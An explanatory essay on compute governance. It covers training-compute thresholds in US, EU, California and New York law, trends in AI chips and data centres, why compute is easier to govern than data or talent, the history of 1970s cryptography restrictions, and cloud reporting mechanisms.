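# Compute as a lever for AI governance, and the limits of that strategy

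## What is compute governance, and how did it become a field?

Compute governance is the use of control over computing power to achieve AI policy goals. "Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and by extension the chips that supply it. A government practises compute governance when it blocks the sale of AI chips to a rival state, buys a supercomputer for its universities, or requires companies to report very large training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of several tools of AI governance, alongside tests that a model has to pass and rules about training data or staff.

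The most capable AI systems need tens of thousands of specialised chips. Very few firms can make those chips, and somebody has to buy, house and power them. Compute governance is based on the idea that a government that can see where the chips go, or decide who gets them, has some influence over who builds advanced AI. People disagree about how strong that influence is and how long it can last.

### Basic terms

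Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. To produce the finished network, called the model, developers run the network on huge amounts of data while a training algorithm adjusts these numbers to reduce its errors.

An AI model requires four inputs: data to learn from, algorithms that set how it learns, compute to carry out the calculations, and talent, the people who make the rest work together. Writing in 2020 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Ben Buchanan called the first three the "AI triad". One input can partly substitute for another. For example, researchers developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with a better idea and about as much data and compute as their predecessors had.

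Around 2010 to 2012, researchers began to train neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers had designed to render images. A GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks. Manufacturers have since built processors mainly for AI. In AI policy, an "AI chip" is a data-centre processor of this kind, such as Nvidia's H100. Sastry and colleagues limit the term to these high-end parts, which excludes gaming cards and phone processors.

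A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one elementary calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. FLOP measures the total number of operations a job takes, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the machine doing it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

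An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision common in training. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations, a figure that recurs in American law, would take one chip more than 3,000 years and 100,000 chips just under twelve days. Real clusters fall well short of their theoretical speed, and at 40 per cent of it the run on 100,000 chips would take about a month.

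For language models there is a rule of thumb that lets outsiders estimate training compute, the total number of operations in training:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model reads in training. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models (2024) reports that the largest has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The method needs both numbers, which many leading developers now keep secret.

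After pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, developers usually refine the model. They may fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores given to its attempts. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce outputs. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular service gives so many answers that their total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Sastry and colleagues judge that most of the world's AI compute goes to inference, and cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference makes up 90 per cent of its own workload.

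### What counts as compute governance

By early 2024 governments were already doing four things that Sastry and colleagues class as compute governance. Two were meant to make more compute available. Governments funded domestic chip manufacturing, to which the United States and the European Union each committed about $50 billion, and they subsidised access for people outside the large technology companies through programmes such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States and a British counterpart. The other two were restrictions on exports, most prominently the US controls on AI chips for China that began in October 2022, and reporting requirements for training runs above a given size.

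Heim, Anderljung and colleagues summarised the same report in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation then based in Oxford. They say governments can use compute for three purposes: to see who is developing what, to shift resources between projects, and to help enforce rules. They think compute suits these purposes because large installations are hard to hide, sellers can withhold chips, engineers can measure what the chips do, and few firms make them.

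Compute governance covers two activities that people often treat as one. One is controlling hardware by deciding who may buy chips, monitoring who rents them, or building limits into the chips themselves. The other is using training compute to decide which models a law covers. A legislature that wants to regulate only the most powerful models can set a compute threshold, which is the number of operations used in training above which the law's duties apply.

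A threshold of this kind does not regulate chips. The developer adds up the operations in its own training run and must meet the law's requirements if the total exceeds the legal figure. A government can therefore set such a threshold without any power over chip exports, as California has. People confuse thresholds with chip controls partly because "compute" means both the machines and the number of operations that a particular run uses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using the number of operations only as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Exceeding the threshold is a reason to examine a model more closely, but it does not show that the model is dangerous.

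Distinguishing control over hardware from the use of compute as a legal threshold helps in judging the objections. Smuggled chips weaken control over hardware but do not change California's reporting threshold. A new training method that needs a tenth of the compute can put a powerful model below a legal threshold, but a country with no chips still cannot train it. Some measures combine the two, which is another reason people confuse them. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set separate reporting requirements for models and for the computing clusters that could train them.

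### How the field grew

Researchers had long known that faster computers helped AI, but Tim Hwang was among the first to ask what this meant for policy. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he complained that most accounts of AI's effects on society mentioned the growth of computing power but did not analyze it. His paper looked at how chip designs and semiconductor supply chains might shape the kinds of AI that people build and where they can use it.

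Also in 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, reported in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold. That pace, equal to more than elevenfold growth each year, did not last. Heim and colleagues, using data from the research group Epoch, give a doubling time of roughly six months for notable models since 2010. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites nearly the same rate, with growth of four to five times a year up to May 2024. Even on this slower trend, compute grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years.

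Forecasts of how long training compute can keep growing at this rate have also lengthened. A 2018 estimate based on OpenAI's data was that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years before cost stopped it. A 2022 replication with a fuller dataset raised that range to 8 to 18 years.

After Amodei and Hernandez measured demand for compute, CSET studied the supply. In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained that advanced AI depends on specialised chips of the newest generation because older or general-purpose chips, though able to do the same calculations, take far more time and electricity. They also found that the supply chain for the best chips ran through the United States and a few allied democracies, which they saw as an opening for export controls. CSET's work brought the subject into the national-security debate in Washington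 two years before the first broad chip controls on China.

People who worked on long-term risks from AI proposed making compute governance its own research field. In 2021, Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier included compute among their suggested research topics and identified three features that might make it easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer by training, built on that list in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a four-part series written under Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative with a mentor from CSET. The third part presents compute governance as a subfield of AI governance.

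Heim put about 300 hours into the document, called it exploratory, and warned that he trusted his judgement on hardware more than his reading of what the trends meant for AI as a whole. He thought the existing literature was small and the data limited. Compute stood out to him from other topics in AI governance because the people he talked to already agreed on a goal, restricting access for "less cautious actors", although they did not agree on any policy for reaching it. In a footnote he called it somewhat likely that governments would tighten export rules on AI hardware and might even legally classify it as a weapon within the next decades. The American export controls of October 2022 came about a year later. Heim also told a commenter that he would change his mind about the growing need for compute in research if evidence showed that better algorithms, not more compute, were the main driver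 of progress.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposes a way to check whether developers who have AI chips are following rules about their use. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Firmware on each chip would periodically save a snapshot of the network weights in its memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove to an inspector how it produced those weights. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could gather a large untracked stock. Shavit intended the scheme to work both within and between countries, without affecting consumer devices or revealing developers' data and methods. Much of the technology did not exist when he wrote, and he offered the scheme partly as a list of technical problems to solve. The paper made verification, meaning checks by outsiders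 that a developer or state is keeping to a rule, a subject that engineers could work on.

Research and policy drew closer in 2023. Several papers, two of them by Janet Egan and Heim, proposed requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute, modeled on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. The proposals were meant to close a gap in the 2022 export controls, which covered chip sales but not rentals. In October, Executive Order 14110 included a provision along these lines. The proposals came first and were available to officials, but this does not prove that they led to the provision.

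In February 2024, Sastry, Heim, Haydn Belfield and sixteen others published a report that gathered these strands into one framework. It set out the properties that make compute governable and how a government could use them, with example policies ranging from an international chip registry to a system that requires several parties to consent before a risky training run can start. A full section covered how such policies could fail or do harm, from leaking commercial secrets to concentrating power. The group came from OpenAI, GovAI, several centres at Cambridge and Oxford, Georgetown, Harvard, Toronto, Montreal and the Institute for Law & AI, among others. It included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the economist Diane Coyle.

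There are reasons to doubt that such a long list of institutions reflects a broad consensus. The paper states that its authors differ a good deal over which of the example policies, if any, would be desirable, and that being an author does not mean endorsing every claim. Several of them worked at OpenAI, a company whose competitors such policies could burden. Heim and colleagues raise this point themselves and call the suspicion "healthy". The group was also small. Heim wrote the 2021 series, co-wrote proposals on cloud customers in 2023 and was a lead author in 2024, and Anderljung's name appears on publications from the same years. Agreement between these publications is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached the same view independently.

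### Compute thresholds in law

Executive Order 14110 brought the first compute threshold into force. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing a powerful general-purpose model (Federal Register, 2023). The company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until the department set other criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, roughly a hundred thousand H100s by the arithmetic above, had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

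Donald Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after it was issued, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The revocation also removed the basis for rules that the Commerce Department had proposed in 2024 to carry out the order's reporting duties. In June 2026, the federal government adopted a voluntary approach with Executive Order 14409. Developers of the most advanced systems may give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier outline. The order rules out any licence or advance approval, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the result as an expansion of voluntary national-security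 oversight over a new category of "covered frontier models".

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower than the American one. Under the AI Act, which Parliament and Council adopted on 13 June 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The two thresholds differ because they had different aims. The European one covered models already on the market, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The American one was meant for the next generation of models. It was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, and no publicly known model had reached it in February 2024, though developers have since passed it.

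State legislation in the US has kept the higher threshold of 10^26 operations. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 used it in California in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. A milder successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Its text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has nearly the same definition. The original wording, described in A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, also required a compute cost above $100 million and had a separate clause for distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from the outputs of a larger one. The governor and legislature then negotiated an amendment, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier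 AI Models* dates to 27 March 2026. In the amended text from the New York State Senate, the definition no longer includes the cost test or the distillation clause.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110: models | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
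| US Executive Order 14110: clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, with networking above 100 Gbit/s | Report existence, location and total computing power | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as adopted in 2024 | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Adopted June 2024; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
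| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Enacted 29 September 2025; in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

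Under both state laws, training a model above the compute threshold brings only the lighter duties. The heavier ones apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. The revenue test limits these duties to companies that can bear the paperwork. New York first defined a large developer by its spending on compute, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes the switch to revenue.

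The laws do not all count the same operations, so their thresholds are less alike than they look in the table. Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run. The two state laws also count any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes. The European count also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Executive Order 14110 gave a figure but no rule for counting. A developer that moves much of its training compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning could therefore stay under 10^26 operations if only pre-training is counted, but exceed that threshold under California's law.

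The rules also differ in how easily their compute thresholds can be changed. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold by delegated act, without new legislation. The Biden order gave the Commerce Secretary similar freedom and required regular updates to the criteria. California's Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the definitions still fit the technology, but as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out, only the Legislature can change them. New York's new AI office may suggest amendments in its annual reports, the first due in 2028.

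## Why is compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent?

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute matters to AI and that governments can control it. Nobody can train a leading model without a great deal of compute. Large amounts of it are detectable, excludable (an owner can keep other people from using them) and quantifiable, and very few companies make the chips. The argument needs both parts, because controlling an input that didn't matter would give a government no say over AI. Research ideas shape AI a great deal, but a government cannot physically confine them.

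### Why compute matters

In his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton reviewed AI research since the 1950s. Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while, but simpler methods that could use more compute then overtook those programs.

Scaling laws put numbers on this pattern. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size and record each one's loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next word. Plotted against training compute, the losses fall close to a curve of this form:

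L(C) = a × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. α is small. If it is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Developers therefore have to multiply their compute to keep progress steady, but they can estimate the gain before they pay for a large run.

A model's loss can fall smoothly while its score on a particular task jumps without warning. Some researchers attribute part of the jump to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer to a mathematics problem. Others reply that a nearly correct answer is often useless in practice. Training compute is therefore a good guide to a model's general ability, but regulators cannot rely on it to predict when a specific dangerous skill will appear.

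Training compute has continued to double about every six months, as Sastry and colleagues described in 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a slightly faster rate for frontier language models, fivefold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

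Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly the fivefold annual growth in compute.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Frontier developers have outpaced supply partly because most AI compute probably goes to other users, which leaves them room to take a larger share. They have also trained for longer. Epoch AI calculates that the length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year and that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit that developers could reach around 2027. If developers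 can no longer take a larger share or train for longer, chip production will determine the pace of AI more directly than it does now, and control over that production will matter more.

Better algorithms make compute a less effective lever, because they reduce the compute that a given capability requires. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that how much this matters depends on whether a policy is concerned with absolute or relative capability. A model of fixed ability becomes cheaper every year and spreads to more people. But as long as extra compute keeps improving results, the few developers with the most compute will probably have the strongest models.

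### A cluster of 20,000 chips

An example shows what control over compute involves in practice. In 2023 Amazon's cloud division announced a supercomputer with 20,000 H100 chips. Nvidia's standard server holds eight of these chips and draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the machine needs 2,500 servers:

2,500 × 10.2 kW = 25.5 MW

Networking, storage and cooling add to this figure. Epoch equates a gigawatt with the power used by about a million American homes, so the servers alone use as much electricity as about 25,000 homes.

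To estimate the work such a cluster can do, assume again that each chip has a theoretical speed of 10^15 operations per second and reaches 40 per cent of it, and that the run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about three times the compute used to train GPT-4 and an eighth of that used to train Grok 4. The run would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations on its fifteenth day. It would have to last about 145 days to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations in the California and New York laws.

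### Detectability

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield wrote in 2024 that tens of thousands of advanced chips "cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously". They had good reason to think so, since an installation of that size needs a large grid connection, permits and heavy cooling equipment, and the biggest sites cost billions of dollars.

Since then, AI data centres have grown so much that a cluster of 20,000 H100s no longer stands out. Analysts now express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. In November 2026 Epoch put the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A Russian news report from the same month, *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026), also citing Epoch, put it at 1.11 million. The difference between the two figures is nearly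 twenty times the size of the 20,000-chip cluster. That cluster's theoretical speed of 2 × 10^19 operations per second is also only a fifth of the level at which Executive Order 14110 required reporting.

Outsiders can find the largest sites without help from their owners. Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* describes how Epoch's researchers search satellite images and permits for buildings and gas turbines. They then count the cooling units outside each building and measure their fans, because nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat. They estimate that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio draws about 691 megawatts, 27 times as much as the servers in the example. A capacity estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn.

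Press accounts contradict each other on how much such a survey misses. Jacobs reports that hidden facilities held about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in November 2025. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, a Polish article about the same project, gives 15 per cent as the share that Epoch had found, equal to about 2.5 million H100s. The Polish version fits better with The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which gives a world total of more than 15 million in January 2026. Most AI compute was therefore missing from the map at that time.

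Coverage has since improved. By November 2026 Epoch was tracking 96 sites with a combined 15.8 million H100-equivalents, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*. If the world total grew about 2.6-fold over the year, as one Epoch estimate suggests, the tracked sites held roughly two-fifths of that total.

Finding a data centre also does not reveal what happens inside. Epoch's researchers, quoted by PurePC, admit that even a perfect analysis of a site might not show who uses it. Most data centres run other work alongside AI, and Sastry and colleagues conclude that only the owner can report which computations are for AI training. Owners could also hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant, although as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. A developer that learned to spread one training run over many small sites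 would be even harder to find.

How easily a data center can be detected in 2026 therefore depends on its size. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and its construction is hard to hide. But a cluster that could have trained GPT-4 in a month is now one small facility among many.

### Quantifiability

Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and their specifications are measurable, including operations per second, memory capacity, and how fast they exchange data with memory and with each other. An inspector can therefore calculate a cluster's capabilities fairly easily, but needs more information to find out what it was used for.

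An outsider who knows only the hardware of the 20,000-chip cluster can calculate that it would perform at most about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, which is above the Californian threshold. At 40 per cent of its full theoretical speed, the cluster would stay well below the threshold. The outsider would need the developer's records to tell whether the run crossed it, or whether the cluster trained one large model or twenty small ones.

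Those records may be poor. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that there is no agreed method for measuring a model's compute and that companies do not always track the exact amount. A developer could also claim that it had divided the compute among several models or wasted much of it. An agreed counting standard and mandatory logs would solve much of this problem, but a regulator would still rely on the developer's cooperation.

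Another weakness, which has become clearer during 2026, is that operations per second no longer describe a chip's usefulness very well, especially for inference. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch's comparison of all AI chips sold by mid-2025 with all those sold by mid-2026. Peak performance in 8-bit operations rose 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks in many steps) rose 4.6-fold.

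The two rates differ because an agent repeatedly draws on a long record of its earlier work. Epoch's calculation assumes 262,000 stored tokens and about 1,000 new ones for each request, so memory and the connections between chips matter as much as arithmetic. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 can do the inference work of eight H200s, the chip that followed the H100, although its advantage in peak operations is much smaller. The measure is uncertain, because when Epoch tested it on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the calculated output.

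Rules based on training compute do not cover this growth. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that existing instruments are based on the assumption that capability comes from one long, expensive computation in one place, and that they typically include no assumptions about inference. Counting chips is still reliable, at least for anyone with access to the building or to sales records, but measuring how much AI those chips can deliver has become harder.

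Epoch has to estimate even the world total from financial reports and analysts' figures, because chip companies often do not disclose their sales. The number of chips to count is also rising fast. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite Epoch's figure of about 20 million AI chips in data centres in August 2026 and expect about 200 million by the end of 2028.

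### Excludability

While one person is using a chip at full capacity, nobody else can use it, whereas any number of people can use copies of a file at once. Whoever physically holds the chip can also cut off another user by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply, so a hacker who breaks into a cluster loses access once the owner notices and disconnects it. But deleting a research paper that has been online for a day doesn't remove the copies people have already made.

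In practice, companies do most of the excluding, through ordinary commercial decisions about who gets compute. Five large American technology companies owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the organisers of the Top500, a list of the fastest supercomputers, quoted by ITPro. A government that wants to deny someone compute can work through these companies, which makes enforcement easier. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a resource as easy to meter and withhold as compute tends to end up in private hands, and that shared pools will be the exception unless somebody deliberately creates them.

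Denying someone a particular chip is easier than denying them compute altogether. Buyers who cannot get the best chips have smuggled them, used larger numbers of weaker ones or rented capacity abroad. In June 2026, LineShine became the first Chinese system in nearly ten years to lead the Top500 list of supercomputers. This is only indirect evidence about AI, since the list ranks machines by the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use. But it shows that China could build a top-ranked supercomputer more than three years after the American chip controls began.

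*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds more broadly that policy proposals often call compute detectable, excludable and quantifiable, then assume without demonstrating it that the necessary technical controls will work. This criticism applies more to limits built into chips than to refusing to sell them, which requires no new technology.

### Supply-chain concentration

The small number of suppliers strengthens the other three properties. A government can ask a few companies where new chips are going, and a refusal to sell works only if the buyer cannot go elsewhere. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues pointed to three companies. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips and depended on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print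 the finest circuits. ASML's technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor could not appear quickly.

Manufacturing is still about as concentrated. According to La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos*, which summarises Stanford University's AI Index Report for 2026, TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, and the fast memory they need comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC opened a plant in the United States in 2025, which spreads production geographically but leaves it with the same company.

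Chip design looks somewhat less concentrated. Nvidia's two Blackwell generations supplied about half of all peak AI computing power in mid-2026, and 73 per cent of the capacity for running agents. Google's newest chip, the TPU v7, supplied about 14 per cent of the capacity for agents. Epoch's sales data also cover Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

Supply also remains slow to respond to demand. The Top500 list of November 2026 had only 27 new machines, the lowest turnover in its history. Its organisers attribute this to AI companies buying up memory and other components, not to a slowdown in technology.

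But no single government controls all the important steps. TSMC is in Taiwan, ASML is in the Netherlands and Nvidia is in the United States, so broad restrictions need cooperation among allies. Restrictions can also undermine the concentration they depend on. Sastry and colleagues warn that a country cut off from the best chips has a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. They expect this to be extremely difficult, but if the country succeeded, the governments that excluded it could no longer withhold chips or know where the chips go.

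### Data, algorithms, models and talent

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on the same four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
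| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the group's judgements, not measurements, and some could change. Algorithms score low on excludability because researchers used to publish them freely. Leading companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-2 in detail but disclosed little about GPT-4. Secrecy makes an algorithm more excludable, but it gives control to the company rather than the government, and it ends as soon as someone publishes or steals the idea. Data has a similar weakness because anyone can copy a public collection, although a company can guard a private one.

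A developer can easily keep a trained model on its own servers, but the model is very hard to recover once its weights leak. Running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training did, so a regulator has little chance of finding every computer that runs the model. Sastry and colleagues therefore want some oversight during development, before copies exist.

If only a few companies produce frontier models, as the "high" for trained models in the last row suggests, a government could regulate those companies directly and ignore their chips. SB 53 does roughly this. Tracking compute also gives the government a way to check what the companies report and a chance of noticing a developer that has not come forward.

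Talent is the hardest input to measure. Citation counts give some indication of a scientist's productivity, but they favour older researchers and vary by field. Governments influence where talented people work by funding education and research and by granting or refusing visas. More direct control would interfere with privacy and freedom of thought and association.

### The RSA episode

Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failure to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s as an example of how hard algorithms are to govern. The full history is more complicated, and it shows why trying to restrict ideas soon leads to restricting people.

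Until the mid-1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the principles of a new kind of encryption. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT turned similar principles into a practical system, RSA. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, and the inventors offered their technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. They received 7,000 requests, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

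In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's papers, and warned that publishing and presenting such work could break arms export laws. Journalists then discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The inventors of RSA held back their report until December, according to Asecuritysite's *The Wonderful World of Bob and Alice* (2023). Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought publication was legal but warned that if a court disagreed, the university could not go to jail for him. In October Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference at Cornell, with the students beside him on the stage. He spoke in their place because a long court case would have been harder on them than on a tenured professor.

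The government took no action over the conference and may never have intended to. A Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), so the letter was not, strictly speaking, a government attempt to suppress RSA.

Officials did then try to control cryptographic research. The Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order in June 1978 after public protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, sought a law restricting research in the field, modelled on the one that protects nuclear secrets, but it had no support in Congress or the White House. In 1980 he objected to research grants for Adleman and Rivest, but the National Science Foundation eventually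 funded both.

The constitutional problem was freedom of speech. A lawyer could describe a lecture as an arms export because foreigners might be listening. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) records that the government applied its rules on technical data to open scientific meetings inside the country. Nobody could be sure that a prosecution would survive in court. Hellman also saw a practical obstacle, because researchers barred from publishing would give a hundred talks first.

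Inman settled for a voluntary system in which authors could send papers to the NSA before publication. By 1982 it had handled about 46 papers, and the agency had raised concerns about two. The system lasted roughly a decade before it broke down as uses for cryptography multiplied.

The government had more success controlling things other than ideas. It could still require a licence to export encryption products, and it had influence over research money and technical standards. The NSA used its influence over standards to get a shorter, weaker key into the national Data Encryption Standard. Publication did less damage than the agency had feared, because for years few people outside governments wanted strong encryption.

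Cryptography should have been an easy case for voluntary restraint. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. One agency had the technical expertise to read them. The AI field is many times larger, and no agency could read all its papers before publication.

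## What can a government do with control over compute?

Sastry and colleagues identify three functions of compute governance: visibility (knowing who builds or runs advanced AI), allocation (changing who gets compute and for what) and enforcement (preventing or responding to rule violations). They describe four mechanisms for each function.

The powers a government needs depend on what it wants to do with compute. It can learn about a training run if the law obliges the developer or its cloud provider to answer questions. It can give researchers compute if it has the money. To stop a run by technical means, it needs either the help of whoever operates the chips or chips designed to allow this.

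### Visibility

A government's cheapest option is to use public information, such as Epoch AI's survey of data centres, to estimate who could train a frontier model. Officials can also combine scaling laws with trends in chip supply to forecast what developers might build in a few years. These estimates show who has the capacity for a large training run, but not how they use that capacity.

A government can use a reporting rule to learn about frontier models before they are trained. Before Executive Order 14110, American officials usually learned of a new frontier model when the public did. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. If the developer has to report at that stage, the government can ask about security and testing while the developer can still change its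 plans.

Both the developer and the cloud provider can report a training run to the government. The developer knows what it is training and why, while the provider knows how many chips the customer used and for how long, because it bills by the chip-hour. On H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim proposed that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A regulator could then compare the provider's figures with the developer's. It would need the legal power to demand both reports, staff who understand them, and a rule requiring providers to verify their customers' identities.

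With these reports, a regulator would know who was training the largest models and could send its testers and inspectors there first. The records would also help after an accident or attack. If investigators traced harmful outputs to a particular model, the cloud provider could shut it down and identify the customer who had deployed it.

The weakest point is that nobody checks the figures developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review covering the European Union, the United States and Britain, found that all three relied on these figures and had no independent technical way to confirm them or to discover a run that a developer had not disclosed.

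A developer can also divide a training run among several cloud providers, much as money launderers divide deposits to stay under a bank's reporting limit. Training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which its developers could in theory have presented as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each. Providers that do not share information would struggle to notice. Companies that own their data centres, such as Google, Meta and Amazon, have no provider to report on them. The reports also create a risk, because a spy or competitor who obtained them would learn a good deal about the state of the art.

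Under California's and New York's laws, a developer does not have to tell the state that it is about to start a large training run, so neither law restores the early warning that Executive Order 14110 required.

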